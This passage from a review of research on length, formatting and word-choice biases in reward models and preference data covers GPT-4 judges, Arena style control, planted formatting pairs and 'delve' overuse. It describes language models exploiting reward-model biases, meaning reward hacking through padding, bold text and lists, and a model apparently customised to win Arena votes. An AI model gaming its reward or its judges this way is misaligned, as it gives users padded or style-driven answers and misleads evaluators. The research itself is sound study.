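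The penalty therefore seems to explain part of the result. Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting model and so is heavily penalised, which is why Singhal and colleagues suspect that the model had to fill the extra space with more descriptive text. This makes "trained on length alone" a slightly misleading label, since what the starting model would normally write also shaped the answers. Even so, whatever the reward models had learned beyond length made almost no difference to how the simulated annotators judged the final answers.

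### Balancing the pairs

One remedy is to remove the bias toward longer answers from the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens. If people had preferred an answer that was 20 tokens longer more often than one that was 20 tokens shorter, for example, the researchers discarded pairs in which the longer answer was preferred until the numbers matched. In the balanced data, knowing which answer is longer does not help predict the label.

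| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The results differed across all three datasets. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, along with nearly all of the reward model's accuracy. This is further evidence that the model had learned little besides length, though balancing also left fewer pairs to train on.

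On Stack, the reward model stopped scoring answers higher for their length and stayed accurate enough to be useful. The language model trained with it gave answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and beat the ordinarily trained model in 57% of comparisons. Longer answers evidently weren't necessary for a better result here. Technical questions may offer other features that are easy to learn.

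RLCD is the exception, because the correlation barely moved. Since longer answers were now preferred no more often than shorter ones, the remaining correlation probably comes from something that tends to accompany length, such as detail, which an answer written under a prompt for unhelpful output may lack. A reward model that learned to reward detail would still give long answers higher scores on average. If so, part of the apparent preference for length is a preference for something that people might reasonably want. Singhal and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the bias is hard to eliminate, and their experiment doesn't establish which interpretation is right.

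They had more consistent success with a method that doesn't target length. They added artificial pairs that ranked an answer people had rejected for the prompt above a good answer to a different prompt. To rank these pairs correctly, a reward model has to score answers by whether they fit the prompt. The correlation fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The trained models' answers averaged 139, 256 and 112 tokens respectively, still longer than those of the starting models.

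### Length as information

A longer answer often tells the reader more, and a person who prefers it for that reason is applying the intended standard. This makes it hard to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, as an example from Singhal and colleagues shows. When asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the WebGPT model first answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After training, it gave a much better answer, correctly choosing iron nails and aluminium nails, but padded it with several sentences about the other options.

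The non-length gain can't handle such cases, since it attributes to length everything that comes with a longer answer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They propose that the perceived quality of an answer has two parts:

- desirability, which covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity and doesn't depend on length;
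- information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

Hu and colleagues measured information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text of an answer is to predict from the question. They then had GPT-4 compare altered answers with its own ordinary ones, so an alteration that made no difference would win 50% of the time. Answers pasted three times were three times as long but contained no more information, and they won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details had about the same information mass as the ordinary ones, and they also lost. But when the researchers asked for detailed answers, these beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects the judgement mainly through the information that longer answers add.

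GPT-4 wrote and judged these answers, so the results might reflect its own preferences. But the study also used human judges, who preferred the concise answers to the ordinary ones in only 10.8% of comparisons and the detailed answers to the ordinary ones in 61.6%. When the competing answer was of similar length, these figures were 29.6% and 56.0%. Under a popular statistical correction for length, the concise answers had a win rate of 35.2%, more than three times their rate with human judges. Such a correction can therefore remove something that people value.

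Hu and colleagues also scored the three kinds of answer with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest, which they call a length bias in the reward models. But people ranked the answers in the same order, and by Hu and colleagues' own argument, that ranking could be a response to information.

Their experiments leave out the most important case, which is the typical answer from a model trained to please a reward model. Such an answer lies somewhere between their "verbose" answers, which contained unrelated material that is easy to penalise, and their "detailed" ones, which covered relevant points thoroughly. Like the paragraph about rolling off the bed, it stays on the topic and says little. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the reader needed the information. In one of their cases, where the task was to decide whether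 a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a discussion of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training that rewards answers according to how many criteria on a list they satisfy. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer answers satisfied more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length made essentially no difference to criteria that required something to be absent. Longer answers can also contain more mistakes, because each added claim may be false. The paper's results on factual accuracy fit this explanation, though they are only correlations. Answers can evidently grow longer because a scoring scheme rewards coverage, without any annotator's habit causing the growth.

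The share of an improvement that remains after controlling for length probably varies a lot between models. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after training on preference pairs. The training added roughly 80 words to the average answer and raised the largest version's win rate against a fixed set of reference answers by 8.3 points. When the reference answers matched the model's in length, the largest version's gain fell to 7.0 points and the smallest version's fell from 4.7 to 3.2. Between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement therefore remained, whereas for WebGPT almost none of the gain in reward did. The two studies used different models, data and measures, so their figures don't contradict each other.

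### Newer reward models

If long answers can deserve higher scores, a test for length bias has to hold the value of the answer fixed. School mathematics allows this because a solution can be made much longer without changing its result. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took problems from GSM8K, a set of such exercises, and collected three solutions to each: a concise correct one, averaging 171 words; an incorrect one, averaging 184; and a version of the correct one that a language model had rewritten at about 477.

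They tested five reward models: one from 2023 based on the language model DeBERTa, and four newer ones, including the leader of a public ranking. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of problems on which the model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last two give the correlation between reward and length, first across all answers in a general benchmark and then among 64 answers to the same prompt.

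| Reward model | Correct, concise | Correct, verbose | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, but it picked the correct one 83.7% of the time when that one was much longer, so it was clearly rating by length. The four newer models instead scored correct solutions lower when they were verbose, which reduced one model's accuracy by 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The rewriting may also have made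 some explanations worse, which would justify lower scores.

The correlations are hard to reconcile with a single "length bias" for each model. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised verbose mathematics most heavily, yet its scores rose with length across the whole benchmark and were almost unrelated to length among answers to the same prompt. Longer answers may be better, or may come from prompts whose answers generally score higher. The last column is closest to Singhal and colleagues' measure, which gave 0.55 to 0.72. The newer models fall far below that range, but the old DeBERTa model does too, so part of the difference probably comes from the answers used in the test.

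Reward models still do badly on a conflict test built from human votes. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) took votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, and selected pairs in which people had voted against the longer or more heavily formatted answer. Five reward models agreed with the voters on 20.3%, 22.9%, 34.1%, 36.2% and 50.7% of these pairs.

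Even a perfect judge would not score 100% on such a test, because selecting only the pairs that the longer answer lost also selects for voters' mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of all pairs and voters pick the worse answer 30% of the time. The shorter answer would then be better in only about 61% of the selected pairs. Four of the five models also score far below 61%, so voters' mistakes are unlikely to explain their scores. However, the test mixes length with formatting, so it can't show which of the two the models were following.

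Training with recent methods still lengthens answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report that language models exploit reward models' bias towards verbosity during policy optimisation. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and converts each reward into

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

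This conversion can magnify a slight preference for length. If four answers score 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.1, the converted values are −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same as for scores of 2, 2, 8 and 8. So when equally good answers to a prompt differ only in length, a tiny bonus for the longer ones produces as strong a training signal as a large difference in quality would.

Li and colleagues also trained a version that reduced the reward for answers that were long relative to others in their group. It performed about as well with considerably shorter answers, so much of the added length was apparently unnecessary. Discouraging length can have side effects, though. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made the model overconfident.

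## Lists, bold text and emojis in preference data

Formatting is easier to test on its own than length, because a program can remove bolding or emojis from an answer without changing its words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced several kinds of formatting from preference data to reward models, and then to the language models trained with those reward models.

### Answers that voters and GPT-4 preferred

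They first counted features in preferred and rejected answers. One dataset came from Arena, where visitors had voted on answers by more than 70 chatbots. Another came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The table gives the percentage of answers with each feature. An affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here are five countries".

| Feature | Voters, preferred | Voters, rejected | GPT-4, preferred | GPT-4, rejected |
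|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6 | 4.5 | 42.8 | 16.8 |
| List | 38.8 | 31.7 | 61.7 | 50.0 |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| Affirmative opening | 7.3 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Emoji | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.99 | 1.40 |
| Link | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.58 | 1.32 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and that GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger. Exclamation marks are an exception, since people favoured them more strongly than GPT-4 did. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. The answers people preferred did contain slightly more of both, but the differences amount to about 55 answers with emojis and 60 with links among some 50,000 pairs, little more than chance would produce.

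In a third dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each answer separately for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average counted as better. Bold text occurred in 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.6% of rejected ones, a much smaller gap than in AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues suggest that formatting has less influence when raters score specific qualities. That may be true of bold text, but lists were about 1.24 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones in both UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval.

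These counts don't show that anyone chose an answer because of its formatting. Better models may use more formatting, and longer answers have more room for it. In AlpacaEval, every pair contains an answer by GPT-4. If those answers usually win, their formatting will be common among the preferred answers whether or not it influenced the judge.

### Identical answers with one feature removed

To hold the content fixed, Zhang and colleagues used seven small open models to generate answers to Arena prompts, selected answers that had a given feature, such as bold text, and removed it. They made 200 pairs of original and edited answers per feature and had several preference models choose between the two versions, counting ties as half a win. A model that ignores the feature should pick the version with it about half the time, and with 200 pairs anything between 43% and 57% could easily be chance.

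| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 84.8 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |

All six favoured bold text, but their preferences differed on emojis and links. GPT-4 rated 53% of the list pairs as ties and almost always chose the list in the rest.

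Like the correlations with length, these percentages don't measure how strongly a feature affects preferences. Even a slight preference for bold text could decide every matched pair, yet it would hardly matter when two answers differ in quality. Removing formatting can also make an answer worse, because it may be harder to read without its list, and deleting a link may delete a source.

Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 reversed its ranking of two different answers after one of them gained formatting. In one example, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers were correct, at about 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 ranked the one with more formal notation first. When the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 ranked that one first instead. This is closer to a conflict test than the matched pairs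 are, but the more formal answer had only a slight advantage, and two selected examples can't show how often such reversals happen.

### From the training data to the scores

FsfairX is a useful case because its training data are public. They consist of about 700,000 pairs from many sources, labelled partly by people and partly by models. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of preferred and rejected training answers with each feature, and the last gives FsfairX's win rate for that feature in the matched pairs.

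| Feature | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40 | 1.74 | 95.5 |
| List | 14.99 | 10.77 | 68.5 |
| Link | 2.15 | 1.89 | 64.5 |
| Affirmative opening | 5.58 | 5.19 | 59.5 |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41 | 15.93 | 28.5 |
| Emoji | 0.49 | 0.61 | 15.0 |

The reward model favours the features that were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and disfavours those that were less common. This holds for all six features. Fewer than 1% of training answers had an emoji, and the rates in preferred and rejected answers differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point, yet FsfairX chose the version without emojis 85% of the time.

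Zhang and colleagues also say that the scores from Zephyr, a chat model trained on UltraFeedback, match its training data, but their figures don't support this. Exclamation marks are slightly less common in UltraFeedback's preferred answers than in its rejected ones, yet Zephyr favoured them 72% of the time. Bold text is slightly more common in preferred answers, but Zephyr favoured it only 37.5% of the time. The researchers derived Zephyr's scores from how much training had changed the probability of each answer, so it isn't a reward model in the usual sense. Even so, the match between data and scores is clear for only one model, and testing it requires an experiment that varies the data.

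### Five hundred planted pairs

Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment with bold text and lists:

1. They took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback whose quality ratings differed by more than one point, which gave them about 71,600 pairs.
2. For the baseline, they deleted every sample that contained the formatting under test, so that the data could teach a reward model nothing about it directly.
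3. They made extra pairs in the same way as the matched test pairs, and labelled the formatted version as preferred every time.
4. They added a small number of these to the baseline data, trained a reward model on the mixture for one pass, and tested it on the matched pairs. The reward model started from Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model from Meta.

| Share of planted pairs | Approx. number | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
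|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not given | 79.5% |

About 500 of more than 70,000 pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5% and the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%. For lists, the first hundred pairs produced most of the increase.

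The planted pairs, however, are unusually effective at teaching a reward model to favour formatting. In an ordinary pair, the preferred answer may be clearer, longer or more accurate as well as better formatted, and the model can lower its loss by learning any of these differences. In a planted pair, only the formatting differs, so the model can lower its loss only by learning to score formatting higher. All the planted labels also agree, and the researchers built the test pairs in the same way. A model would probably need many more pairs to learn the same preference from an annotator's mild liking for lists, spread over thousands of varied comparisons.

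The baseline reward model, which had no bold text in its training data, still chose the bold version 57.5% of the time, or in 115 of 200 pairs. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant bias. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 4% of the time. If the effect is real, one possible source is Llama-3-8B-it, which used bold text in more than 40% of its own answers. Deleting formatted examples from the preference data wouldn't erase what the model had learned earlier.

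### How policy optimisation changed the formatting

The researchers then used the reward models to train language models. In the first experiment, Llama-3-8B-it wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst answer to each. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-it on those pairs with DPO (Rafailov et al.). Bold text and lists became more common in its answers whichever reward model picked the pairs, including the baseline.

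The baseline result is odd because that reward model had shown no preference for lists in the matched pairs. Zhang and colleagues take the result as evidence that filtering is not enough. It also suggests that lists can become more common even if the reward model does not favour them directly. If the reward model scores thorough answers higher and thorough answers tend to contain lists, training will still produce more lists, as may have happened with length on RLCD.

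The second experiment used a starting model that hardly ever used bold text and a reward model trained with planted pairs for both kinds of formatting. It compared three methods. Offline DPO generates all its training pairs from the starting model. Iterative DPO runs in three rounds and generates new answers from the updated model each time. PPO scores new answers throughout training. The last two rows of the table show models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, with reward models that had seen more preference data and none of the planted pairs. The first two columns give the percentage of answers with each kind of formatting, the third gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, and the last gives the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

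| Language model | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |
| Iterative DPO, other team | 41.5 | 48.7 | 31.3 | 82.1 |
| PPO, other team | 7.9 | 57.4 | 33.4 | 74.1 |

Repeated sampling made a large difference to bold text. The starting model used bold in about one answer in 270, so with five answers per prompt, fewer than 2% of prompts would have a bold answer to choose. Offline DPO therefore has few examples to learn from. Iterative DPO has the same problem in its first round, but the updated model uses bold more often, so the next round has more bold answers to reward.

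The other teams' models show that this can happen without planted pairs. With ordinary preference data, one of them went from using almost no bold text to using it in 41.5% of answers, more than any model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Win rates on AlpacaEval doubled or tripled, while scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, moved by a few points in either direction. The models may have become better at open-ended answers, which GSM8K doesn't measure. But some of the gain may come from formatting, because GPT-4 judges the answers on AlpacaEval and the correction for length doesn't remove an advantage from bold text.

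### Style control on Arena

Zhang and colleagues ran the matched-pair test only on models, which leaves open how much formatting sways people. The best evidence comes from Arena, which ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes, with one score per chatbot. In August 2024, its operators tried to separate style from the rest. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added four style features to the formula:

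P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here s is a chatbot's score, each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The features are length and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. Each difference is relative to the total for the two answers,

z = (feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B),

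followed by a rescaling that makes the weights comparable. An answer of 520 tokens is thus only slightly longer than one of 500 (20/1020, or 0.02), while an answer of 40 tokens is much longer than one of 20 (20/60, or 0.33).

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
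| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two chatbots are equally good, a length advantage of one unit on the rescaled measure gives a 56% chance of winning. A one-unit advantage in lists gives less than 51%. If length is left out of the formula, the weight for lists is more than three times as large. Much of the voters' apparent taste for lists therefore seems to be a taste for longer answers, or for whatever longer answers contain. The first table's figures for human voters may partly reflect length too, since they come from the same site and don't allow for it.

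Controlling for style changed the ranking considerably. Several chatbots shared sixth place before the correction.

| Chatbot | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

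The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, apparently ranked as high as they did partly because of style. However, LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. If a question calls for step-by-step reasoning, an answer that provides it will be both longer and better, and the formula will attribute its advantage to length. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to settle the matter.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

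In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, which quickly took second place on the site, then called LMArena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Visitors had voted on a different version from the one Meta released. Meta's announcement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), attributed the LMArena score to "an experimental chat version" without explaining how it differed. In a statement on 8 April, which Willison also quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

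LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, added the released version to its site and changed its rules. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version did far worse, ranking 32nd according to a social media post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

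The same month, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to LMArena's style control, and the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. Emojis had a weight of −0.004, practically zero, which fits Zhang and colleagues' claim that people don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis. A cheerful tone seemed to help, as very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

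So Maverick probably didn't win its votes because of the emojis. It may have picked them up along with the cheerful tone, or from a preference model that favoured them, as some preference models in the matched-pair test did. Neither LMArena's statement nor Meta's announcement describes the customisation, and the two versions may have differed in more than style. But the drop after style control suggests that style accounted for part of the experimental version's success.

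### Voters who are not annotators

People who vote on such sites differ from the annotators in earlier sections. *compar:IA* describes the French government's version, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors need no account and receive no pay, rankings or badges. They usually ask their own question instead of one a researcher assigned, and they learn which models they compared only after giving feedback. The developers argue that, without explicit incentives, the votes reflect spontaneous public engagement more than annotation work.

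Volunteers are not paid per item, so they have no financial reason to rush, but they also have no duty to check an answer. This makes plausible the developers' warning that some visitors may judge by length, tone or formatting. The developers also caution that the ranking depends on who chooses to take part and what they ask. Because visitors are asked only to pick the better answer, it is hard to call a preference for lists a departure from the instructions. Whether it is an error depends on the intended standard, which a later section discusses.

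Hired annotators don't reliably do better. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

### Preference pairs with no annotator

Some preference data are labelled without judging individual answers. In a recent recipe called delta learning, a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer is automatically labelled as preferred. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that any stylistic difference between the two models then predicts the label. This regularity comes from how the data were produced, even though no annotator introduced it.

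They calculate how well a single feature predicts the label. Suppose that the larger model uses bold text in a share p of its answers and the smaller one in a share q. A guesser who sees only the bold text picks the answer that has it, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. If p is at least q, the guesser is right with probability

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q).

With shares of 70% and 30%, this is 70%. More data from the same two models won't reduce it, because new pairs will have the same tendency.

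An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. If half the prompts are mathematics and half are coding, both models use headings equally often overall, so headings seem harmless. But a language model can tell mathematics from code, so it can use headings to identify which model wrote an answer 80% of the time.

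Actual preference pairs showed large regularities in length and formatting. When Qwen3-4B supplied the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the preferred answer was longer in 81.7% of pairs, compared with 55.3% in a dataset that drew on many models and a language-model judge. Pairs from the OLMo 2 family had almost no length difference, so Curci and colleagues looked at formatting there. On school mathematics, a simple classifier that used only features such as bold text and heading marks scored a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models, and essentially always for another pair of models.

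Language models trained on such pairs were about 27 percentage points better at telling preferred from rejected answers than models trained on the judged data, but they gained less from the training. For a small OLMo 2 model, the judged data raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. One would expect this if training had rewarded the larger model's style more than the quality of its answers.

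Curci and colleagues couldn't remove the stylistic features directly, since these vary with the kind of prompt, so they tested the explanation by adding models. They collected answers from nine models in three tiers of ability and always labelled the answer from the higher tier as preferred. The average gain was larger than with single pairs of models for three of the four models they trained, rising from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B, and fell slightly for the fourth. All four gained less than with the judged data. The improvement is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that formatting was responsible, because using nine models also made the answers more varied and changed the gaps in quality.

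## Favoured words, from "delve" to OpenAI's goblins

A liking for a particular word is harder to find in preference data than a liking for bold text, because most words occur in very few answers. Researchers have therefore tended to start with the words that language models overuse and look for the cause. The best-known of these words is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024) asked in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* whether the people who rate answers during training could be responsible.

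### Twenty-one words in scientific abstracts

Juzek and Ward counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical papers, to find which had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They set aside words with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. "Delves" had risen the most in PubMed, from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

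The table gives occurrences per million words for some of the 21. The PubMed column is an average over all years.

| Word | PubMed | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183 | 23 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 163 | 316 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 60 | 1,049 |
| boasts | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

GPT-4o-mini used "delves" much less often than its predecessor and "underscores" 17 times as often. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that raters may have reacted to the overuse, though differences in their method could also have contributed.

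The models probably didn't copy these frequencies from their training text. Most of the 21 words were far rarer in preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, although a few, including "boasts" and "surpasses", were not. Juzek and Ward also compared two versions of Llama 2, one with only general training and one that Meta had trained further as a chatbot, partly on human preferences. They measured how well each version predicted a text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The general version scored 1.62 on people's abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's. The chatbot version scored 1.05 and 0.89, so the later training had made ChatGPT's abstracts easier to predict than people's. Newer Llama models showed a smaller shift in the same direction. These results point to the later training but not to any particular part of it, and they may reflect differences between ChatGPT's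 abstracts and people's other than the 21 words.

### Do readers prefer these words?

If raters caused the overuse, people should prefer texts that contain the words. Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write two versions of the same abstract, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. They recruited 201 people in India to choose between such versions and kept 607 ratings.

Overall, participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). In half of the 30 pairs, the version with the words had "delve" in its first sentence. Participants chose the other version about 58% of the time in these pairs, judging by the published coefficients (p = 0.023). They had no clear preference in the rest. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already recognised "delve" as a sign of machine-written text. They also concede that forcing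 ChatGPT to use specific words made some abstracts worse. In one of these abstracts, the findings "surpass previous knowledge".

Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), avoided that problem by having a model generate its own text. It compared two versions of Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct. Meta had trained Instruct further, partly through learning from human feedback, a term the study uses for both reward-based training and methods that use preference pairs directly. Both versions continued 9,853 PubMed abstracts from the halfway point. "Nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in Base's continuations and 51.4 times in Instruct's, an increase of more than 8,000%. Such percentages are unstable because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words. The study's list of words that Instruct used more often also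 included "radar", because a few of the abstracts were about radar. But the list included 28 of 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of language models.

Instruct differs from Base in other ways, including training on example answers. Juzek and Ward argue that none of the other steps is known to cause overuse. This is a reason to suspect human feedback, but it doesn't rule out the other steps.

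For the preference experiment, they proceeded as follows:

1. Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts.
2. The researchers discarded versions outside 90 to 110 words and those with any of the 21 words from the first study, since readers might recognise them.
3. They scored each remaining version by adding up how much Instruct had increased its use of each word, in per cent, and dividing by 1,000.
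4. They paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions of an abstract and kept 30 pairs with large differences in score and similar lengths.

The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7. A single "nuanced" is worth 8.3 points, so the scores depend heavily on that word.

The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, about 90% of them in Africa. After excluding people who failed attention checks, answered too fast or completed too few items, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

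Juzek and Ward call this result highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which gave an estimate of 0.524 (z = 33.20). That z-score compares the estimate with zero, but it should be compared with 0.5, which would mean no preference. The z-score implies a standard error of about 0.016, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the preference exists.

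A preference this small could still matter if it is real. In the idealised two-answer calculation from the section on length, with β = 0.1, policy optimisation would turn a 52.4% preference into about 72%.

"Nuanced" doesn't fit the explanation well. Its use increased more than that of any other word, yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" did. If so, readers' tastes had changed since people gave the feedback used to train Llama, and later experiments can't measure the original preference for the most conspicuous words.

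### The raters or the rating task

One of two kinds of explanation that Juzek and Ward consider for such a preference is the raters' background. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have picked up a generational change and accelerated it. Many raters also live in the Global South, and some commentators have suggested that "delve" is more common in their varieties of English, such as Nigerian English. The first study found no sign of this in a collection of texts from around the world. But that collection has only about a million words for most varieties, and "delve" occurs one to four times per million words in the larger datasets they examined, so a difference between countries would be hard to see.

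The other explanation is the task itself. A worker who has to compare two unfamiliar texts quickly may take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. In their first study, Juzek and Ward link this to reports that such workers are often underpaid and under time pressure. This explanation resembles the suggestion that people prefer long answers because length looks like thoroughness.

Neither experiment can separate these explanations, because neither included a comparison group from elsewhere or varied how much time people had. The second experiment also excluded nearly half of its participants, many of them for rushing or failing attention checks. That is normal practice, but if haste causes the preference, the people who remained would show less of it than the real workforce.

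A later study makes it less likely that dialect is the whole explanation. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete news sentences and compared a 12-word stretch of each completion with the same length of the original ending. In English, "emphasize" occurred in 5,180 of 100,000 completions and in 16 of the originals. The model also overused verbs with similar meanings in 24 of the 34 languages. Raters' habits in one variety of English wouldn't directly produce that, although a model could carry a habit from English into other languages. The study compares a finished model's writing with people's, so it doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

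Preference training may also encourage patterns larger than words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) proposes that it encourages a construction in which a writer corrects a statement for emphasis ("not a tool but a partner"), but acknowledges that this is an inference from the work on words.

### OpenAI's goblins

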